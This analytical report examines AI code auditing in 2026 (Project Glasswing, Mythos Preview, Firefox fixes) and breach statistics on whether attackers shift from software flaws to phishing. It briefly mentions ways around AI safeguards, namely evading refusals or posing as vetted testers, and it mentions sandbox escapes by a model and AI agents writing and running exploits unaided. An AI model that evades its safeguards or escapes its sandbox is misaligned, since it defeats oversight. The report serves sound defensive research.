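In a campaign that Google's analysts named after its malware, BRICKSTORM, intruders in such a position went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attribute the campaign to suspected Chinese groups that broke into US law firms, technology companies and other service providers. By the time the intruders were discovered, many victims had deleted the logs from the time of the break-in, so investigators often couldn't tell how it had begun. In at least one case, the intruders got in through a zero-day.

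After getting in, the intruders relied heavily on genuine passwords, some of which their malware had probably captured on the network devices. In at least two cases they copied whole virtual servers, including ones that stored passwords, and read the copies without switching them on, so the security software in the copies never ran. They also logged in to internal code repositories with valid accounts and downloaded the contents.

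The thieves stole source code, including that of widely used business products, and searched software developers' email for information about flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A group that has the source code can look for unknown flaws and then attack the product's users. Google's analysts call this a likely purpose of the theft but do not report seeing it happen. If they are right, a theft that relies on a password today could produce several zero-days next year for use against companies that had no part in the original breach.

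Thieves may steal source code from an AI lab's suppliers, which could make the lab's firewall easier to attack even if the lab changes nothing. They may also steal the lab's own code and use AI tools to search it for flaws. If the lab has already found and fixed those flaws, the stolen code is less useful for planning another break-in, although it may still reveal valuable training methods.

### Softer software

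When attackers shifted targets in Google's figures, they mostly moved from well-defended software to less well-defended software. They used flaws in graphics drivers instead of flaws in the sandbox, and used more zero-days against business products and fewer against browsers. Google's incident responders still found that software exploits were the most common way into the organizations they investigated, ahead of stolen passwords and phishing.

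An attacker who switches to phishing doesn't show up in a count of zero-days. But the total has stayed between about 60 and 100 a year since 2022, and it would probably have fallen if a large share of attackers had given up on exploits, unless newcomers made up for those who left, which is possible. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spyware to governments, than to state espionage groups. Groups that attack for money used nine, up from five the year before.

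The total could also have stayed stable even if hardening worked, because attackers may now use more flaws, and spend more money, to achieve what they once could with fewer. Several of the attacks on phones in 2025 used three or more flaws. Ten attacks that each need a chain of three flaws take thirty flaws, where ten would be enough if each flaw worked alone. This applies mainly to phones and browsers. A single simple flaw is still enough to attack many enterprise products, so an organization that depends on them gains little from the high price of a browser exploit.

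Charrier and colleagues think the low number of browser zero-days suggests the defenses are working, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some attacks may go uncounted. Changes in detection have strongly affected the count before. Known zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributed most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. At least 12 of the 58 would have stayed unknown if Apple and Google's Android team had not started labeling exploited flaws in their security notices.

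Attackers hiding their work better probably doesn't explain the whole decline in detected browser attacks. Spyware companies attack both browsers and phones, and detected phone zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in the year that detected browser zero-days reached their low. Part of that rise came from longer exploit chains and researchers recovering more of each chain, but it is hard to see why the same companies would have become better at hiding only their browser attacks.

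Newer figures suggest that zero-day counts are becoming a less complete measure of exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Greig's news report on the study, *Google* (2026), gives 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These figures include flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was available. At the same pace, the full-year total would be about 210. The analysts attribute the increase to faster attacks on high-risk flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days, and think attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Organizations that are slow to install patches therefore face more danger even if the number of zero-days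 stays the same.

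## AI code auditing in 2026 and how much it covers

An AI model first found a previously unknown software flaw in 2024, at Google's Project Zero. The number of such discoveries stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a review by the think tank IAPS. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500, and by October Anthropic and its partners had reported well over 100,000. These discoveries protect users only once the flaws are fixed and users install the fixes, and far fewer flaws have reached that stage.

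### How an audit works

The model first maps the program to find which parts handle data from untrusted sources and what an attacker would want to reach, so that it can concentrate on the riskiest code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude then starts several subagents, copies of itself that each scan part of the code.

Each subagent looks for places where the code may not do what its programmers assumed, and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. One flaw Claude found was in NSS, a library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. Two computers setting up such a connection can agree on optional features called extensions. NSS reserved space for 22 extensions, but there could be 23, and the last would overwrite neighboring memory.

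The auditor then tests the hypothesis. For NSS, this can mean setting up a connection with 23 extensions and watching for a write past the end of the reserved space. Testing rules out hypotheses that sound right but are wrong, perhaps because another part of the program already checks the length. A logic flaw may not crash anything, so its test has to show the harm, for example by logging in as one user and reading another's files.

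The model or a programmer then writes a fix, repeats the attack to confirm that it fails, and runs the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else broke. In a scanning service that Anthropic announced in August, a person must review and approve every patch, according to the news site TNW (2026). This rule is sensible because AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out.

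Finally, the software maker releases the new version and users install it. The auditors then have to start again, because programmers keep changing the code. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for companies, gained recurring scans in October and can now spot flaws that reappear (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*).

### Firefox and the claim that defects are finite

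Mozilla has had two Claude models audit Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It fixed the 22 in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed another 271 flaws, which an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview had found.

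Most of the 271 flaws found in the later audit were probably already in the code during the first. If all of them were, Opus 4.6 had found 22 of at least 293 flaws, or under 8 percent. The comparison shows that nobody could have judged from the first audit how many flaws were left. It isn't a fair test of the two models, because the later audit may have covered more code or used more computing time.

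Mozilla's engineers are nevertheless optimistic. Browser makers had long accepted that they couldn't remove every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all with automated tools that missed much of what an expert would notice. If a model can cheaply find whatever an expert can, those months of work no longer give the attacker an advantage.

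The engineers report that they have found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. They also haven't seen a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They don't expect future models to uncover incomprehensible new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. They write that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all.

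A weakness in this argument is that a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss some examples of each, just as a proofreader who knows every spelling rule still misses typos. Programmers also add new flaws while auditors remove old ones, so the number of defects, though finite, may never reach zero.

Mozilla itself adds the condition that people must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes more of it, programs could become too complicated for anyone to follow, and flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as the models improve. This condition will be hardest to meet at companies where AI writes much of the code, which surely include the AI labs.

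Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox normally updates itself, which helps patches reach users quickly. In his essay for CSO, Schneier points to much less favorable cases, such as internet-connected devices whose makers have no security team, and large organizations that must test each update before installing it.

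### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to audit their own widely used software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the open-source work as of November 2.

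| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates (suspected flaws) | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest drop comes at review, because people have examined only 17 percent of the candidates. The rest may well be real, since the firms confirmed 94 percent of those they checked. Anthropic attributes the drop between confirmed and reported flaws to limited capacity. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

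Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also gave two less worrying reasons for the low number: many reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. By November, the recency of the reports was a less convincing explanation.

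Anthropic also counts 733 advisory identifiers for its findings, 230 in the international CVE catalog and 503 on the code-sharing site GitHub. The total exceeds the number of patches because a flaw can receive an identifier before its patch is ready, and a single flaw can have both kinds. Only some of the advisories are public so far.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports fewer fixes than Anthropic does. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, with 15 new fixes since early September. Anthropic's summary rose from 421 patches to 629 in roughly that time. The ledger withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure deadline has passed, which may explain part of the difference. By either count,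 Anthropic is finding possible flaws much faster than they are being fixed, since it added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same two months.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding, so the increase mostly indicates double counting. Garrity takes it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence for that concern, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

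The partners' figures are much larger and harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News's report on Anthropic's announcement. This number comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if partners with more findings were more likely to reply.

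By contrast, VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic. A company can fix a flaw in its internal systems without publishing a CVE entry, and public credits are incomplete even for widely used products. A reader of Schneier's blog counted only three flaws credited to Claude in the release notes for Firefox 150. So the small number of CVE entries doesn't disprove the 129,000 figure, but outsiders cannot confirm it either.

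Some partners are releasing many more patches. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622, according to TNW's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). But ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as struggling to fix its flaws fast enough, so money and staff don't remove the bottleneck in patching.

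Companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteer maintainers. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger number for Anthropic's own systems, but it doesn't break the issues down by type or mention whether AI found them.

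The public figures allow only a crude estimate of the cost per flaw. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits. If the partners had spent all of it on finding the 129,000 flaws, the average would be about $775 per flaw. They may have spent less or added their own money, and the estimate excludes the wages of everyone who checked the findings and fixed the flaws.

Anthropic now lets maintainers receive reports straight from the model, to get around the shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends this service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The data-transfer program curl was among the first projects to publish the results. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

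That is far below the 94 percent that the security firms confirmed. One reason is that the firms accept some real flaws that a maintainer would dismiss. Another is that curl's code is unusually clean, and even a careful auditor produces mostly false alarms when few flaws remain. Suppose a model raises ten false alarms in every program it reads. If it also finds 90 real flaws in a program, 90 percent of its reports are right, but if it finds only two, just 17 percent are.

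### How much of the gain was due to Mythos

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organization that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between finding flaws and writing exploits for them. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

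The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier goes further and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's more cautious verdict fits the evidence better, since nobody has published a comparison of the models on equal budgets.

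Epoch AI suggests that the practical advantage of Mythos was that it raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately. Better exploit writing probably helped reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Garrity's comparison in September seems to weaken the claim about severity. Of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Mythos may still have been better than its predecessors, but someone who relied on Claude's ratings would have treated far too many flaws as urgent.

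Mythos Preview's first audit of curl found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Several AI tools had already scanned the code, and Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos would otherwise have caught.

### What "comprehensive" can mean

A program that several audits have left nearly free of findings may still contain flaws. Suppose it starts with 1,000, and each pass finds 80 percent of those that remain. Three passes leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, which is eight flaws. Now suppose that 5 percent of the flaws are invisible to the method, perhaps because they depend on an interaction that the model never considers. If h is the invisible share, the share left after n passes is

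(1 − h) × 0.2ⁿ + h

With h at 5 percent, no number of passes can bring the total below 50 flaws.

| Pass | Found, none invisible | Left | Found, 5% invisible | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 760 | 240 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 152 | 88 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| 5 | 1 | fewer than 1 | 1 | 50 |

The defender sees only the audit's findings, which are almost the same whether 50 flaws remain in the program or none. In both cases, the audit finds almost nothing new by the fifth pass. The defender can therefore infer from a falling number of findings that this method is nearly exhausted, but not that the code is clean.

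An attacker with the same model would also miss the 50 invisible flaws, so only the visible ones matter here. After three passes by the defender, a pass by the attacker would find about six of the remaining visible flaws, and after five passes probably none. The defender can find the visible flaws first by running enough passes before each release, and has a further advantage if the attacker cannot get the source code.

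The 50 flaws that the defender's model misses matter a great deal if the attacker uses a different model. If that model also misses 5 percent of flaws, but an unrelated 5 percent, one pass would find about 38 of the 50. The defender's best response is to audit with a second model as well, which would leave only two or three flaws that both models miss. Models that have learned from much the same code probably miss some of the same flaws, so the attacker would find fewer than 38 and the second audit would also help less.

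Both calculations optimistically assume that every pass finds 80 percent of the remaining flaws. The easiest flaws are found first, so later passes by the same model will probably find a smaller share. But many flaws are of little use to an attacker, and only 1.3 percent of the AI-found flaws in TNW's report were confirmed to have been exploited.

Some evidence from curl suggests that different tools find different flaws. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that after Mythos Preview had finished checking the code, the security startup AISLE found six flaws that received CVE entries. If that is right, Epoch AI was wrong to infer that the earlier tools had left almost nothing to find. The six low-severity flaws from Anthropic's later scan also suggest that earlier tools missed flaws, although some of the six may have been in new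 code.

Attackers will often have a different model, because Anthropic's public ones refuse most hacking work. In a test with 50 tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes access for vetted professionals who test systems by attacking them. With that access, the safeguards blocked none of the tasks, and the model completed 34. An attacker could try to get around the safeguards or pose as a professional, but a capable state might prefer its own model.

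Models also improve after an audit. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Code that passed an audit in April may fail the same audit with a newer model, and attackers will eventually have equally capable models.

### What reading code cannot settle

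Even a perfect audit of the source code would leave much of an organization's security unexamined. A program may correctly allow only administrators to delete files, but the list of administrators is in a database that changes from week to week. That list may still include a contractor who left last year, and someone has to inspect the live system to find out.

Login code can likewise work as intended when a thief enters a stolen password. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) advises companies to search for passwords that programmers carelessly left in the code. An audit can find those, but not a password that malware copied from an employee's laptop.

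AI code auditing cannot predict what employees will do when someone deceives them. At a bank in Project Glasswing, an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. The attacker did not need a flaw in the bank's code to target it. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the fraud, so AI can also be useful against deception.

A company usually can't read the code of a supplier's closed product or cloud service, so it depends on the supplier to audit it. Even when the company has all the source code, an attacker may tamper with the systems that turn it into a finished program. Malicious code would then be in the product but not in the source code that auditors read. Auditors also can't find a device attached to a server, or a server the company has forgotten it owns, by reading code.

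AI audits have begun to cover some of this. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Claude found the issues in 25 open-source projects, and that they included silently disabled protections. A line in a configuration file can turn off a protection that is sound in the main code, so an auditor has to read both.

*Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes another use, in which Claude maps the code an attacker could reach in a particular installation, then removes or restricts whatever that installation doesn't need. The flaws remain but are harder to reach. Unlike another pass of the same audit, this also helps against flaws the model cannot detect. If the 50 undetectable flaws are spread evenly through the code and half of the code becomes unreachable, an attacker can reach only 25 of them.

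Models can also analyze binaries, the finished programs that computers run, without the source code. Anthropic allows vetted users to have Claude analyze malware this way, and Schneier expects that AI will soon be able to find flaws in commercial products from a shipped copy alone. A lab could then audit the closed-source software it buys, but so could anyone else with a copy, and normally only the supplier could fix the flaws they found.

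Live settings are harder to cover because the auditor needs access to the running systems. DeSouza, an executive at Google Cloud, describes a tool from the security company Wiz that combines code analysis with information about a customer's cloud setup to look for weaknesses that attackers could exploit immediately. This is a vendor describing its own product, but the approach could catch the forgotten administrator that a code audit would miss. DeSouza also warns that defensive AI systems need protection. An attacker who took over such a tool would have an up-to-date list of the company's weak points.

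## How attackers got in during 2025 and 2026

If attackers had begun to move away from code, investigators would be counting fewer break-ins through software flaws and more through people, suppliers, configuration or hardware. The change would come after the hardening and be larger at organizations that had hardened their code than at those that hadn't. Published figures rarely allow this test, because most are shares of cases pooled from all kinds of victims, but a large shift should still be visible in them.

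### Two reports on the same year

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of breaches using data from police forces, security firms and national response teams. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials (passwords and other login secrets) for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48 percent of breaches, a rise of 60 percent. That figure overlaps with the others because it includes breaches regardless of how the attacker got in.

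Verizon's analysts blame slow patching. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations had fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before. The analysts think the number of new flaws made it harder to decide which to fix first.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated a different set of attacks in the same year. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) lists exploits as the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, accounting for 32 percent of intrusions this time. Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, rose to second place at 11 percent, while email phishing fell from 14 to 6 percent. Among intrusions into cloud services, voice phishing was the most common at 23 percent, and exploits accounted for 6 percent.

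A journalist could accurately report from these figures that attackers had turned to software flaws, by comparing exploits with stolen credentials across Verizon's many contributors. Comparing two kinds of deception in the cases Mandiant's clients brought to it would support an equally accurate report that attackers had turned to deceiving people by phone.

The cloud figures are probably the closest either report comes to describing an organization with well-hardened code. A cloud provider maintains the software and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, so the customers' accounts and employees are often easier to attack. The attackers in these cases mostly didn't use exploits, but the figures cover a single period and don't show whether they had used them before.

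The move from email to voice phishing is the best-documented displacement in the two reports, and it doesn't involve code. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that automated defenses against fraudulent email improved and attackers switched to live conversations, which such defenses can't easily filter. Attackers often call an IT help desk and persuade staff to reset an employee's second login check. It is less clear whether voice phishing fully offset the decline in email phishing. Together, the two methods made up 17 percent of intrusions in 2025. Their combined share fell from 2024 if voice phishing made up more than 3 percent of intrusions that year, and otherwise held steady or rose.

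The share of groups Mandiant observed that attack for money also fell, from 55 to 41 percent, while the share of espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent. Espionage groups often exploit flaws in edge devices, so this shift could have kept the share of exploits high even if no group changed its methods.

Like Microsoft's figures, these are all shares of a total, so they can rise while the count falls. If total breaches had dropped from 1,000 to 600, Verizon's rise from 20 to 31 percent would mean that breaches through software flaws fell from 200 to 186. The same percentages could also reflect a large increase in exploitation.

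Neither report can be used to measure the effect of AI audits, because the data end too early. Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025, and Mandiant's end in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, the first model to find hundreds of flaws, came out in February 2026, and Project Glasswing began in April. The reports do provide a baseline, in which exploits were already either rising or holding steady as the most common way in.

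### The first quarters with AI audits

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, publishes quarterly figures from its incident responders. Its *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025) attributes a sudden jump in exploitation largely to ToolShell, a single exploit chain against Microsoft SharePoint servers. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q4 2025* and Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) cover the decline that followed. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) and Johnson's *IR trends Q3 2026* (2026) extend the series to September 2026.

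| Quarter | Exploited public-facing applications | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | under 10% | most common |
| Q3 2025 | 62% | behind exploits |
| Q4 2025 | nearly 40% | second |
| Q1 2026 | 18% | 35% |
| Q2 2026 | behind phishing | over 50% |
| Q3 2026 | 33% | slightly over 33% |

The shift from exploitation to phishing up to June 2026 is weak evidence of displacement, although the order of events fits it. Exploitation had fallen by more than two-thirds from its peak by March. Project Glasswing then started, and phishing climbed to over half of cases. But most of the fall in exploitation came before the project began, and Talos attributes it partly to emergency patches for the SharePoint flaws. A quarter later, phishing had dropped back to about a third of cases and exploitation was almost level with it.

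Small samples make these swings larger. If Talos handled 50 cases a quarter and exploits accounted for a third of all intrusions, the observed share would vary by chance between about 20 and 46 percent in most quarters. One widely used exploit can move the share much further, because a single wave of attacks produces many related cases.

Beazley Security investigates ransomware for clients that include an insurer's customers. It publishes the overall growth in incidents as well as the share for each way in, which allows a rough count of each. Its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found 38 percent more reported ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The counts below set the second quarter at 100 incidents and assume that the cases with a known way in are typical of the rest.

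| Way in | Share, Q2 | Share, Q3 | Count, Q2 | Count, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 67% | 47% | 67 | 65 |
| Exploited external service | 14% | 28% | 14 | 39 |
| Everything else | 19% | 25% | 19 | 34 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 138 |

The share of break-ins that used stolen credentials fell by 20 percentage points, but criminals used them about as often as before. Exploitation of software flaws nearly tripled, and use of the remaining methods, mostly ClickFix, also grew. So criminals seem to have exploited more flaws without giving up the other routes.

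This is a shift toward exploiting code, and it happened while software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate. Beazley Security thinks the fixes are part of the cause. Microsoft shipped more than 900 in September, compared with 50 to 150 in a usual month, and most security teams can't install that many. Meanwhile, attackers compare the patched code with the old version to work out what the flaw was. One company's ransomware cases from a single quarter can't establish a trend, but Talos's figures for the same quarter don't suggest that attackers are moving away from exploits either.

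### Many more known flaws, somewhat more exploited ones

AI audits have greatly increased the number of known flaws, but attackers use only a few of them. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted twice as many serious new flaws in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the first half of the year. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) uses the US government's catalog of exploited flaws up to the end of September, and Google Threat Intelligence Group covers January to August.

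| Tracker | Comparison | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Q2 2026 with Q2 2025 | +100% (serious flaws only) | about level |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | +45% | +10% |
| Rosendahl | To the end of September, with a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January to August 2026 | doubled within the period | +71% a month over the 2025 average |

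In every row, disclosures rose faster than exploitation. The trackers with later data also found larger increases in exploitation, which may mean that exploitation is catching up with disclosure. But the difference may only reflect how each tracker defines an exploited flaw. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, a third of them in website software such as WordPress plug-ins. Its count included old flaws that attackers had only just started to use. Google's analysts counted 141 in eight months, all newly disclosed.

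VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which VulnCheck describes as close to the rate for all flaws, 1.4 percent. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The overall rate is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in six months, divided by the number of flaws published in those months. Of the flaws added, 30 percent were more than a year old, and without them the overall rate would be about 1 percent. AI-found flaws have had little time to attract attackers, so they may turn out to be exploited somewhat more often than average.

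Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws Google's analysts identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. The analysts think this is largely because researchers point AI at the most sensitive software.

An AI agent discovered one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. The discovery helped customers who installed the fix at once, but those who took 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, were exposed for more than a month to attackers who might never have found the flaw themselves. The analysts call such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

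Attackers are also using AI to find flaws. In May 2026 Google's analysts described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. Signs that AI wrote the code included a severity score the model had made up. The group planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but its own mistakes probably got in the way, and the tool's maker has released a patch. The case matters mainly because criminals had the exploit, when zero-days had mostly been a weapon of well-funded attackers.

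### Relative price

Economists would expect attackers to respond to the price of one route compared with another. The price of a break-in is roughly

price per break-in = cost of an attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

If a fraudulent phone call costs $160 to prepare and works one time in 50, a break-in by phone costs $8,000 on average. An attacker who can get the same access for less through a software flaw will tend to use the flaw. AI can lower the cost of either method, and audits can raise the cost of using a flaw, so the method attackers choose depends on which of these changes is largest.

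AI makes it easier to attack through code when it finds flaws faster than defenders patch them. An organization has roughly as many open flaws as the number that arrive each month multiplied by the months each stays open. If ten relevant flaws arrive each month and each stays open for 32 days, about 11 are open at once. If twenty arrive and each stays open for 43 days, about 29 are. An organization can therefore become easier to attack through code even while its suppliers' products improve.

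Google's September analysis fits this mechanism. In 2025 attackers exploited an average of 10.5 newly disclosed flaws a month, about eight of them zero-days. In 2026 they exploited an average of 18 a month, 11 of them zero-days. Flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch existed therefore rose from about 2.5 to about seven a month, while zero-days rose by about three. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, when there were 22. The average for the other seven months was about nine.

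A patch shows where the flaw was, so an AI model studying it has much less code to search than one looking for a zero-day. In September the analysts only suspected attackers of using this shortcut, as Greig reported, but in November they had direct evidence. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed server on which several AI models compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without human help. On Windows, exploits that appeared after a patch had nearly vanished by 2013. AI may be making them profitable again where patching is slow.

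Deceiving people is also getting easier. Mandiant reports that attackers use language models to tailor their approaches to each victim, and Verizon found that voice and text messages fool more people than email does. In Talos's third-quarter cases, callers posed as the IT help desk and talked employees into opening a genuine remote-support program. None of this requires AI, though. Kutscher writes that 2025 was not a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that AI appeared in only 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That percentage may be too low, since a victim who takes a convincing call usually can't tell whether AI wrote the script.

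The invented prices below show how the two changes interact. A "slow to patch" organization has many unfixed flaws, while a "well audited" one has fixed its own code and installs its suppliers' fixes quickly.

| Situation | Through code | Through people | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $8,000 | People |
| AI speeds up exploits; slow to patch | $3,000 | $8,000 | Code |
| AI speeds up exploits; well audited | $50,000 | $8,000 | People |
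| AI also makes impersonation cheaper; slow to patch | $3,000 | $2,000 | People |
| AI also makes impersonation cheaper; well audited | $50,000 | $2,000 | People |

In the second and third rows, the same technology leads attackers to target code at the organization that is slow to patch and to keep targeting people at the one that is well audited. Since many more organizations are slow to patch than well audited, industry-wide figures would show a move toward code. The third quarter of 2026 may be an example. An AI lab that fixed its code well could face more deception in the same year that the average company faced more exploits.

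In the fourth row, attackers target people because impersonation has become so cheap, even though nobody has hardened any code. A rise in fraudulent phone calls would then not show whether audits had displaced any attackers.

The most capable attackers don't always need their most advanced methods. Talos attributes several recent break-ins at telecommunications companies to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, and to other groups linked to the Chinese state. They got in with valid passwords and a flaw that became public in 2023. These groups could surely use more advanced methods, but many victims can still be breached without them. A third of the newly exploited flaws in Rosendahl's count also dated from 2025 or earlier. DeSouza, the Google Cloud executive, expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, with a "critical window of risk" until then. On this view, much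 of the shift away from attacking code is still to come, because most organizations' code hasn't yet become the harder way in.

### What would show displacement at well-audited organizations

A convincing study would compare the number of break-ins by each route at organizations that had audited and patched their code with the number at similar organizations that hadn't. Suppose researchers followed 100 companies of each kind and found these numbers of break-ins a year.

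| Route | Audited, before | Audited, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| People | 30 | 45 | 30 | 40 |

The comparison group suggests that, without the audits, the audited companies would have had 50 break-ins through software flaws and 40 through people. They had 10 and 45. On that estimate, the audits prevented 40 break-ins through flaws and displaced five to people, or one in eight. Looking only at the change over time at the audited companies would make displacement seem like one in two, because break-ins through flaws fell by 30 and those through people rose by 15. If break-ins through people had risen to only 35, below the expected 40, the result would instead point to a diffusion of benefits, meaning that the audits also reduced break-ins through people.

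Researchers could do something like this by comparing Project Glasswing's partners, which got access to Mythos Preview at the start of the project, with similar companies that had to wait for comparable models. Both groups would need to share their incident records and the dates on which they installed their fixes. A fair comparison group would be hard to find because the partners are mostly large makers of widely used software.

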